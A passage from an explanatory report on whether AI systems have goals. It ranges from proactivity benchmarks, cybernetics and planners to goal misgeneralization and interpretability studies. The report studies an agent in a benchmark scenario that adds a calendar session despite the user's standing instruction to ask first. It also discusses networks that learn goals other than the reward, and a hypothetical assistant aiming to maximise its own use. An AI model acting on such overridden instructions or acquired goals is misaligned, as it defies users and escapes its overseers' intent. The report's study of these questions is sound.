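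*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests initiative inside a conversation. In one of its 198 dialogues, a user has finished planning an event and mentions that she will load her car the next day. A reply that advises her to pack in reverse order, so that the things she needs first come out first, counts as proactive, while one that just wishes her a safe drive does not. The researchers fixed the criteria for each of the 624 scored turns before seeing the model's reply. Models often picked up unstated needs early in a conversation but did worse on turns like this one, after the user had signalled that the task was done. The best of the 16 models passed only 37.2% of these turns, and 14 passed less than 20%. People seem to like such additions. In 80% of the comparisons where raters had a preference, they chose replies written under the proactive criteria over the same model's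 ordinary ones.

### Several days with the same user

Testing a single suggestion cannot show how an assistant's earlier conduct affects whether people want its help later. Oh, Do and colleagues therefore built Proactivity-Gym (*Foundations of Proactive Agents*, 2026), which simulates seven to ten days of an agent's work in each of ten scenarios, such as research, shopping and business. A language model plays three versions of the user, which differ in how far they let the agent go on each task. The agent can prepare material without showing it, make a suggestion, or act without asking. Preparing is a useful addition to Horvitz's options because the agent can work now and interrupt later. In some cases the agent should do nothing, because the opportunity has passed or the problem has already gone away.

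The researchers tested 23 configurations of nine models and three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex). Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for finding and meeting needs, at 65.1 out of 100. It handled urgent and less urgent work in the right order only 51.7% of the time, and matched the user's preferred level of intervention 52.4% of the time. The other models scored below 20% on the order of work and between 39% and 51% on the level of intervention. Picking one of the three levels at random would match about a third of the time. Skill at the work itself was only weakly correlated with getting the order right (r = 0.31) and with matching the preferred level of intervention (r = 0.34).

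These runs had the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Oh and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting, which raised the first score from 50.0 to 58.9 but did not consistently improve how well the model matched the user's preferences.

Thirty students and professionals then responded to scenarios. They accepted correct help that would compete with the user's current work in only 26.7% of responses, but accepted help prepared while she was away in 97.8%, even if it needed correcting the next morning. In one scenario, the user has told the agent always to get her confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. It does so on Day 2, but on Day 4 it adds a session that causes no conflict and tells her afterwards. When the agent switched from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, as it does here, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points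 on a five-point scale. When it switched back, trust rose by an average of 1.27 points.

The participants read about these agents but did not use them, so the percentages are rough guides at best. The calendar scenario also involves an agent disobeying an instruction, which is worse than misjudging a user who has expressed no preference. Still, the results suggest that the harm of a wrong act in Horvitz's formula should include some of the help the user will refuse afterwards.

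### Serving a goal and having one

The assistants in these tests differ in how much they reason about what to do. *On Proactive Human–AI Systems* (Grosinger, 2022) defines artificial proactivity as the ability to "autonomously initiate anticipatory action based on reasoning", with the aim of affecting people or their surroundings. A robot that brings a backpack to someone preparing for a hike is responding only to the present situation. If it forecasts a thunderstorm at the destination, it may warn the hiker instead. An agent can also decide through reasoning not to act. A hard-wired response to an outside trigger is reactive under this definition.

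A script that forwards every email containing the word "urgent" is therefore not proactive. Liu and colleagues' small predictor is harder to classify. It learned its responses from examples, but the few milliseconds of arithmetic it does on each event may not count as reasoning. If it doesn't, the predictor chose when to help better than the language models it replaced, even though it does not reason.

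Grosinger also sorts proactive systems by where their goals come from. Some recognise what a person intends and help her achieve it. Others receive an explicit goal and use their initiative to pursue it. A third type works "from first principles". It has a general model of which situations are desirable, how events will develop if it does nothing and what it could change, and it acts when it finds an opportunity. Such a robot can act without anyone giving it a goal for the occasion. However, its goals may still be derived, because its designers supplied the model of what is desirable, and that model usually represents people's preferences.

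Most of the benchmarks test for the first type. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer is what the user would accept, what she later asked for, what her remarks implied or how much she wanted the agent to do alone. Oh and colleagues say that their definition of proactivity combines Wooldridge and Jennings's goal-directed initiative with the anticipation of needs, but their scores also measure how well an agent serves the user. A high score is good evidence that a system can infer somebody's goal and act on it acceptably, but it doesn't show that the system has a goal. In Horvitz's formula, G is the user's goal, and the program contains only an estimate of how likely she is to have it. LookOut could put the probability that she wanted an appointment at 95% without having that goal itself.

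A program that works out what its user wants and then does it arguably has at least the goal of helping her. LookOut's utilities come close to a stored goal, since they rank outcomes and determine what it does. But a user could replace the utilities with the two thresholds they imply. The program would then only compare one probability with two numbers, yet it would behave exactly as before and get the same score on the benchmarks.

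The tests are also bad at detecting whether an assistant has a goal that differs from the user's, because they count any departure from her wishes as an error. An assistant whose training had given it the goal of being used as much as possible would make too many suggestions, as most of the models tested by Lu and colleagues did. But so would a model that had learned to offer help whenever it was prompted, because the prompts in its training conversations called for a helpful answer, and its rate of false alarms would be the same. Researchers could tell the two apart by setting up a test in which staying silent increased the assistant's use, and seeing whether it then made fewer suggestions.

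## Goals written into a program by its makers

Goals are easiest to look for in machines whose makers deliberately built them in, as engineers have done for over two thousand years. *The Engineering of Purpose* begins the history with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, whose water clock needed a vessel that kept a constant water level as water ran out. A toilet tank works in much the same way. When the water drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve. As the tank refills, the float rises and shuts the valve. Moving the float along the link that joins it to the valve changes the water level.

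In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) built a general account of purpose on mechanisms of this kind. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock's makers had a purpose in building it, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because its movement has no final condition to reach. A gun doesn't qualify because the person who aims it can just as well fire at random.

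Most purposeful behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the machine does next. A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this works. Let e be the torpedo's error, the angle between its heading and the direction of the ship, and suppose that at each step the rudder turns the torpedo back by k times the error:

new e = e − k × e = (1 − k) × e

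If a torpedo starts 20 degrees off course and each correction is half the error, the error shrinks to 10, 5 and then 2.5 degrees. If each correction is 2.5 times the error, the error becomes −30, then 45, then −67.5 degrees, and the torpedo swings further off each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this failure in a machine that chases a moving light. They compare it with the movements of patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Because of this similarity, they suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback of this kind.

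"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" judges purpose only by an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. By that standard, a torpedo and a cat chasing a mouse are purposeful in the same sense, although the cat also predicts where the mouse will be. But the paper also holds that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not just an interpretation. A person who decides to drink selects that purpose, and the muscles act without the person directing each one. In this report's terms, the paper's definition concerns ascribed goals, while its remark about drinking is closer to describing a stored goal.

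### Taylor's objection

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, replied that the definition admits far too much. It would count a roulette wheel with a weight fixed to it as purposeful. It would also count a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, because the clock's final condition then stands in a definite relation to another event. Almost every process ends somewhere, and an observer can call that end its goal. Taylor suspected that we identify the right end as a torpedo's goal only because we already know what people use torpedoes for.

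He also saw a difficulty with goals that are absent from the surroundings. A woman who searches her house for keys she left at the office is acting for a purpose, but the house contains no keys to send her signals.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected emphatically to almost everything in their paper. They accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful and widened their classification to include it and the compass needle. Their best example was a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a driver. In both cases, the man should expect the car to turn when he does.

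The car is a good answer to the broken clock. If the man had run left instead of right, the car would have gone left too, whereas the clock, if wound a day later, would not have adjusted itself to still stop at midnight. So the test of purpose is what an object would do under changed conditions, and how it behaved once is poor evidence. This doesn't settle the case of the weighted wheel, or of a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from wherever you put it. One can follow Rosenblueth and Wiener and call the marble purposeful, but then the word has very little to do with wanting.

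Taylor gave his own account in a rejoinder the same year. He held that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires some outcome, believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about, and acts because of that desire and belief. He used "desire" and "belief" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. The account covers the case of the missing keys, because the woman believes that they are in the house. It excludes the torpedo, unless a torpedo can have beliefs and desires.

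### Goals held as data

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began developing in 1957, contained a description of the situation it was to reach, whereas the homing torpedo contains no description of a sunk ship. Using a method called means-ends analysis, the program compared this description with the current situation and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If that action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. Around 1970 researchers at the Stanford Research Institute used a related method in STRIPS, the planning program for their robot Shakey. For each action, STRIPS listed the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts that the action makes true and the facts that it makes false.

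Suppose that a hospital robot is at its charging dock and a blood sample is on the ward. The robot can move, pick things up and put them down. Its stored goal is "the sample is in the laboratory". A means-ends planner would work backwards from this:

1. The sample is on the ward and should be in the laboratory. Putting it down in the laboratory would remove the difference.
2. To do that, the robot must be in the laboratory and holding the sample.
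3. To hold the sample, it must pick it up, which it can do only on the ward.
4. To be on the ward, it must move there from the dock, which it can do now.

The plan is to go to the ward, pick up the sample, go to the laboratory and put the sample down. The programmers supplied the actions and their conditions, and somebody supplied the goal, but the program found the order itself.

The robot does not need a signal from anything in the laboratory, and the stored sentence can describe a situation that never comes about. A planner, like the woman, can therefore search for missing keys. But its plan works only while the world matches the planner's description. If somebody locks a door after the planner has finished, the robot needs some way to detect the change and a rule for what to do next.

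### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, computer scientists working in Melbourne, developed a design for programs that must act in changing conditions. Its main idea, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is that an intention is a commitment that limits further deliberation. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Its beliefs are its current information, which may be wrong. Its desires are its preferred outcomes, which may conflict. Its intentions are the outcomes it has committed to, along with the plans selected to achieve them. The plans usually come from a library that programmers wrote in advance, specifying when each plan applies.

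If the hospital robot runs such a program, and has already picked up the sample, one cycle might go like this:

1. Update beliefs. A message arrives that cleaners have closed the main corridor, and the program replaces "main corridor open" with "main corridor closed".
2. Generate options. The program looks for plans that serve a desire and apply under its present beliefs. It finds two: deliver the sample by the back corridor, or return to the dock and charge. The plan that uses the main corridor no longer applies.
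3. Adopt an intention. Delivery has the higher priority, so the program commits to it and records the back-corridor plan.
4. Execute a step. The robot drives to the lift. It doesn't yet carry out the rest of the plan.
5. Reconsider. The program checks whether the sample has arrived or the delivery has become impossible. Neither is the case, so it keeps the intention and starts the next cycle.

On the next pass the program already has the intention, so it doesn't need to weigh delivery against charging again. This is the practical advantage of having intentions as well as desires. A program with only desires might turn back for the dock whenever its battery dropped by one per cent.

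Suppose the laboratory closes early, the sample will not keep overnight, and no other laboratory can take it. The robot's response depends on how strongly its program commits it to an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguished three kinds of commitment, based on what makes the agent give up an intention. In the table, φ stands for the intended outcome, here that the sample is in the laboratory.

| Commitment | Keeps the intention until the agent | When the laboratory closes | When the doctor cancels the test |
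|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | believes φ | waits at the locked door | delivers the sample anyway |
| Single-minded | believes φ, or no longer believes φ is possible | gives up | delivers the sample anyway |
| Open-minded | believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | gives up | gives up |

The open-minded agent gives up when the laboratory closes because, in Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can only have goals that it believes are possible. In the last column, the laboratory is open and the cancellation removes the delivery from the robot's desires. A single-minded robot still carries the sample across the building, because delivery remains possible and its program does not check whether the delivery still serves a purpose.

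All of these conditions depend on what the agent believes. If the message about the early closing never arrives, the single-minded robot waits at the door like the blind one, so an onlooker couldn't tell them apart.

Reconsidering everything at every step takes time. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often a program should do it, using a simulated grid world where agents scored points by filling holes that appeared and vanished. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious ones reconsidered after each step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious ones when it changed fast. How firmly a program should hold to its intentions is therefore an engineering question whose answer depends on the program's environment.

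### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA handed control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, to a program called Remote Agent. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory had developed the program. Ground controllers normally send a probe a timed list of commands, but for this experiment they gave Remote Agent a set of goals for a stretch of time, such as photographing asteroids for navigation at certain intervals and running the ion engine in between. They had also given it a model of the spacecraft, with rules about what each device needs and which activities cannot happen together.

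The software had three main parts. A planner worked out which activities the goals required, in what order and when. For example, the spacecraft had to turn before its camera could point at an asteroid. An executive turned each activity into commands and carried them out. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the readings from the devices with the model, inferred what had failed, and looked for a way to work around it. Like a BDI program, Remote Agent kept an estimate of the current state, a set of goals and a plan it had settled on, though it was not called a BDI program.

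The experiment began on 17 May. The team simulated some faults, and in the first, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The executive could not complete its plan, so the planner produced a new one that allowed for the camera staying on. The next day, the engine did not stop when it should have. The team halted the experiment and traced the fault to two parts of the executive that were waiting for each other.

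On 21 May Remote Agent ran a new, shorter scenario with the rest of the simulated faults. When an electronics unit stopped responding, the software reactivated it. It ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and when a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, it switched to steering without it. NASA reported that the two runs together had met all the experiment's objectives.

The flight test lasted a few days and used faults that NASA had chosen, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the software would have been on a long mission. It is much better evidence of where the software's goals were. The operators had written the goals down, the planner read them, and the commands that reached the engine and the camera depended on them. During the failure of 18 May, the plan in memory still included stopping the engine, but that entry had no effect while the executive was stuck.

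### What a label proves

The programs described so far have parts that their makers named goals, beliefs and intentions. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, had warned AI researchers against taking such names seriously, calling them "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a data structure GOAL, or a procedure UNDERSTAND, may mislead many people, herself first of all, into thinking that the program has a goal or understands something. He advised giving the part a meaningless name such as G0034 and then seeing whether anyone still found the claim convincing. He thought the General Problem Solver would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

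McDermott was right that a label doesn't make an item in a program a goal. Renaming every GOAL in the hospital robot's planner to G0034 would not change the robot's route. A stored goal specifies an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. One can test whether an item does this by changing its contents, and nothing else, and seeing whether behaviour shifts to suit the new target.

The change in behavior has to suit the new target. Deleting a random line of a program usually changes what it does, often by crashing it, but that doesn't show that the line was a goal. It is also wise to repeat the test from different starting points and with an obstacle in the way. Moving a pin on the cylinder of a music box changes the tune, but the pins specify movements. If you hold down one of the metal teeth, the cylinder keeps turning and the box doesn't produce the missing note some other way.

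An item labelled as a goal may have no effect on what a program does. A badly written robot's program might contain the line GOAL = "sample in laboratory", while the code that drives the wheels never reads that line and always follows the same route. If someone changes the line to "sample in ward refrigerator", the robot still goes to the laboratory. The means-ends planner does use its goal. If the goal is changed to the refrigerator, the planner plans a different last journey, or a shorter one if the sample is already on the ward, and nobody has to rewrite the actions.

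The toilet tank also passes the test, in a small way, because moving the float makes the water settle at a new level after either a full or a partial flush. A homing torpedo passes if refitting its sensor to respond to a different sound would make it pursue a different ship. The weighted roulette wheel passes too, which is awkward, since moving the weight changes where it stops. One could answer that the weight only pushes the wheel and doesn't specify anything, but it is hard to say why the float does more. I would be more cautious about what a pass means than about the test itself. A pass at this level shows that some part of the machine fixes the outcome, which is a long way from Taylor's desire and belief. The planner does much more, since a new goal can make it choose different actions in a different order, while the tank can only open or close one valve.

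Only some BDI programs pass the test. In AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao published in 1996, a goal works largely as the name of a plan to look up. Given the goal "deliver sample", the program runs a plan that its programmers filed under that name, and if the plan finishes without an error, the goal counts as achieved. If a programmer mistakenly filed a plan for sweeping the floor under that name, the robot would sweep the floor and record a delivery. If someone changes the goal to one that has no plan, the program has nothing to run. McDermott's complaint applies to such a program almost word for word. Other BDI programs store a description of the outcome, check it against their beliefs when a plan ends, and try another plan if it is still false. These programs pass, but only for goals that their plan libraries cover.

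Remote Agent passes the test for any goal that its model of the spacecraft covers, because its planner built each plan from whatever goals the operators had supplied. It would have failed during the deadlock, because no change to the plan could have stopped the engine. An item counts as a stored goal only while the rest of the system acts on it.

The inbox assistant's standing instruction probably passes the test too. If the owner replaced "anything urgent" with "anything from my sister", a capable model would flag different messages, including ones worded in ways nobody had listed. But we would learn little about the draft to her colleague by editing that instruction. If the goal behind the draft lies in the model's trained numbers, there is no programmer-written line to change.

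## Goals a system acquires in training

Training produces a network of numbers, none of which is labelled as the goal. The reward is part of the training procedure, and researchers have built simple cases in which the trained program competently pursues something else. The reward is still the obvious candidate for the goal, because the developers chose it and the algorithm adjusted the network to get more of it. This is why people say that a program trained to score points in a game wants points.

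### What the reward changes

In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of an error, which the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives as

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

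Suppose a robot gets no reward for opening a door and a reward of 10 for picking up the parcel behind it. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each correction is half the error. On the first run, the estimate for opening the door stays at 0, because no reward follows and the estimate for picking up the parcel is still 0. Picking up the parcel then gives an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, opening the door gives an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The robot will now tend to open the door, although opening it earns no reward.

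The reward changes a network's later behaviour by changing its weights. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that the reward usually arrives after the network has processed an input, so it doesn't affect how the network processes that input. Once training is over, developers can switch the reward off and the network will behave as before. One exception is algorithm distillation, a method in which the network receives its past rewards as part of its input and can use them to choose its next action.

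A network could still end up aiming at reward, for instance if it learned to recognise what its trainers score. But other goals might also fit its training, so the claim that a network aims at reward needs evidence, as a claim about any other goal would.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing how well programs perform on levels that were not in their training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which a character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the program gets a reward only for collecting the coin.

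In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks on video game levels where the reward came from reaching a coin at the end. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The networks still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the networks' skill carried over to the new levels but their behaviour appeared to serve something other than the reward.

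A short argument shows why training could not rule this out. Let R be the reward for getting the coin, and let R′ be an imaginary reward for reaching the end of the level. During training the coin was always at the end, so for every run τ

R(τ) = R′(τ)

If the developers had used R′ instead, the algorithm would have received the same numbers, made the same corrections and, with the same random draws, produced the same network. The training record therefore fits "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally well. The network learns whichever one its design and the algorithm make easier to learn, and running right was apparently easier.

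Results on this game need a baseline, because a character that ignores coins will still run into many of them. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the network got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a network would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their networks missed the real coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a weak influence.

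The failure is also easy to reduce. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the networks much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later handle coins placed anywhere. The argument about R and R′ would predict this, since the two rewards now sometimes differ in training and the algorithm can respond to the difference.

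Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in other games:

| Training | Change at the test | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of the runs counted |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

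In the game with keys, the network sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display, which it had already collected. In the yellow line case, the target during training was both yellow and a line, and nothing in the training favoured one property over the other, so going to the gem is a mistake only if the developers wanted the network to seek lines.

### A wrong goal or a habit

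Another of Langosco and colleagues' tests casts doubt on the common account of CoinRun, which is often described as a case of a program learning the wrong goal. Their training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high estimates at the end of the level, and having a coin there made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor's moves had matched the critic's estimates, the character would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

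A goal specifies an outcome, but "keep going right" specifies only a direction. A level in which the only way to the end first led back to the left would help to show which of the two the network had learned. The maze experiment is better evidence of a goal, because reaching a corner of a maze often requires first moving away from it, and the network made the turns that each new maze required.

Psychologists ask a similar question about animals. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) distinguishes goal-directed actions from habitual ones. An animal chooses a goal-directed action for the outcome it expects, but performs a habitual action in response to a cue that was present when the action earned a reward, whatever the outcome is now worth. Psychologists test for the difference with outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the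 lever, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, for example by pairing it with illness. When the rat returns, the lever no longer delivers anything, so the rat cannot learn the food's new value by pressing. If pressing was goal-directed, the rat should press less.

*Predictive representations* (2024) reviews experiments, going back to those of Adams and Dickinson in 1981, that test whether rats keep pressing a lever for food that has lost its value. After moderate training the rats press less, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Before the test, an observer might have said that both groups had the goal of getting food.

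Many researchers explain the difference with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores how good each action has proved to be. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what that result is worth, and calculates the action's value when needed. Suppose pressing brings a pellet with probability 0.9 and a pellet is worth 1. Both learners value pressing at 0.9. When the pellet's worth falls to 0, the model-based learner multiplies 0.9 by 0 and stops pressing. The model-free learner's stored value is still 0.9, because it was not pressing when the pellet lost its worth. If each unrewarded press then corrects a tenth of the error, the value falls below half its original level after seven presses.

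The CoinRun networks were trained with a model-free method, and they kept running to the end of the level even after moving the coin had made the end worthless. This resembles the behaviour of an overtrained rat, but the rat had a chance to learn that the food was now bad. The networks' weights were fixed, and nothing on the screen indicated that the end no longer brought a reward. So the experiment doesn't show that they would have kept running there if they could have detected the change. If running to the right was a habit, it was a flexible one, since the networks timed their jumps to obstacles in levels that were not in their training.

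Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if it fits the pursuit of some reward better than it fits a fixed rule. They checked this only in a small grid world, not in CoinRun. In the grid world, a path to the target's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a memorised route that got stuck had a probability of 0.07.

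The devaluation test has problems too. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reports that more recent accounts trace habits to simple repetition and question whether they are model-free learning at all. Garrett, Allan and Daw argue in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (2023) that a model-based system can also keep choosing an action after its outcome has lost value. For example, a planner with an outdated value for the pellet would keep pressing the lever.

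Stopping does not prove much either. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* considers a version of the test for language-model agents and warns that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. A network trained on thousands of games in which a red light marks worthless food could learn to stop at the red light without predicting any outcome. The paper therefore relies on interventions inside the agent as well as on its behaviour.

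### Goals from a history of learning

Butlin's criterion for having goals is weaker than this test. On his account, a system has goals, and is therefore an agent, if it learned to produce outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode of interaction. The robot that learned to open the door qualifies because it learned to do so from the reward that came later. An image classifier such as AlexNet does not qualify, because training corrects each of its answers against the right label, and its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

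Model-free and model-based learners both qualify, since model-free learners pass credit back to earlier actions in a sequence and model-based learners look ahead to later ones. The hospital robot's planner does not qualify, because its programmers supplied its model and it learned nothing. A network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's moves doesn't qualify either, even if it behaves identically.

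The last verdict is hard to accept for anyone who ascribes goals in order to predict what a system will do, since the same predictions hold for the copy. Butlin replies that we should look at how a system learned rather than at the moment of choice. Neither AlexNet nor a network that plays Atari games does much reasoning before an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons because they learned differently.

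Butlin says he isn't describing the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, so a CoinRun network could act from habit in the psychologist's sense and still have a goal in his. Since he explains a system's actions by their contribution to reward, the network's goal would seem to be the reward, which here means the coin. Running past the coin would then be a failure to achieve its goal, whereas Langosco and colleagues describe it as success at a different one. Butlin's sense gives a standard for judging the network's performance, but the description "move right" is more useful for predicting where it will run on the next level.

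Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that planning, in which a system uses a model of its environment to search ahead, adds the capacity for what may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

On the 2022 account, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals, because its predictions during training do not affect the text it receives next. Further training by reinforcement learning can give it goals if its outputs affect its later inputs. The model behind the inbox assistant may well have had such training, since many developers now train models on tasks that take several steps. If so, it would have a goal in Butlin's sense, though perhaps not one related to answering colleagues.

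### Signals for the cheese

Several explanations fit the behaviour of these networks, so researchers have also looked inside them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five region of squares at the top right of the maze. In about 5,000 test mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice depended partly on the layout. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near.

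About halfway through its calculation, the network produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, each laid out like the maze. The researchers found eleven grids in which high numbers appeared where the cheese was. They replaced these grids with the corresponding ones from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. One would not expect 100% in the first case, because both cheese positions may lie down the same branch. The 11% means that the grids also carry other information.

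The researchers also set a single number in one grid, out of 32,768 numbers in all, to a high value by hand. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well the further the place was from the route to the top right corner. Editing all eleven grids helped a little, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

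This is close to the test that a planner's stored goal passes, and Mini and colleagues call the grids goal representations. However, the grids contain the position of the cheese, which would count as a belief in the hospital robot's planner. If someone changed the planner's entry for the sample from "on the ward" to "in the lift", the robot would go to the lift, but its goal would still be to deliver the sample. The weights between the grids and the choice of move are what make the network go to the cheese, and the edits did not change those weights.

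### Plans inside networks

Stronger evidence that a trained network can look ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by a model-free method. From the network's internal signals, they could read from which direction the player would next step onto each square and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Together, these signals formed a plan that the network worked out before moving. When the researchers altered the signals, the network followed the altered plan.

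The Sokoban network learned to plan although nobody gave it a planner, so the word "model-free" describes how a network was trained, not how it chooses actions. Model-free training alone is not enough to conclude that the CoinRun networks acted from habit.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a small case of planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal signals for the word "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted signals for "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

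The word "rabbit" fits the definition of a stored goal fairly well, since it specified how the line should end and the earlier words changed to suit it, though the goal was very short-lived. Butlin argued in 2022 that a model that looks ahead only to predict the next word is still not acting, because it doesn't choose its words for their effect on later inputs. Anthropic had also trained Claude in ways other than next-word prediction, so it is hard to tell which kind of training produced the planning.

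In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in a language-model agent that had to reach a goal square in a grid. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and trained probes, small programs that try to read particular information from a network's internal signals. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with plans for the next few moves. But reading a plan from a network is weaker evidence than changing the plan, as the rhyme and Sokoban experiments did, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

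### Telling a stored goal from the appearance of one

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes intervention tests to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one. Stabilising a goal seems to require that it last through disturbances and changes of context, so testing for this takes more than changing the contents of a signal and seeing whether behaviour follows.

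The maze network would do poorly on this requirement. It works out the position of the cheese from each new picture, so if someone removed the cheese halfway through a run, it would have no record of where the cheese had been. Its general tendency to approach cheese lasts because it is in the weights, but when the cheese is far away, the network heads for the corner instead. By contrast, Remote Agent's written goals stayed in memory while the software dealt with faults and made new plans.

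A goal should also combine with other goals and with new knowledge. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a runner who can combine the goal of running the Boston marathon with the goal of avoiding injury. The paper calls combining goals with new knowledge perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Devaluation tests one case of this, where the new knowledge is that the outcome has become worthless.

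Researchers could test the inbox assistant in the same way. Suppose its mail contains the colleague's request to move Thursday's call to Friday and a later message to everyone cancelling the call, so that accepting Friday would achieve nothing. If the assistant reads both messages and still drafts the acceptance, the draft looks like a learned response to requests of that form. If it drafts nothing, it may have been aiming to get the call arranged, or it may have learned that a cancellation usually ends an exchange. To tell which, researchers would need to find a signal inside the model for the arranged call and change it to, say, a call with somebody else. If the model had stored the goal of arranging the call, it should then write to that other person, using whatever wording and day the new case required.

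## Ascribing goals to explain and predict behaviour

Most people who explain what a program did cannot look inside it. They can only ascribe goals to it based on its behaviour, as the owner of the inbox assistant did when she found the draft. In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist John McCarthy both asked when doing so is worthwhile.

### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair it. An ascription can therefore be legitimate but of little use.

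McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, and on when it is a degree below. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no opinion about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes the philosopher John Searle calling this his favourite exaggerated claim about computers.

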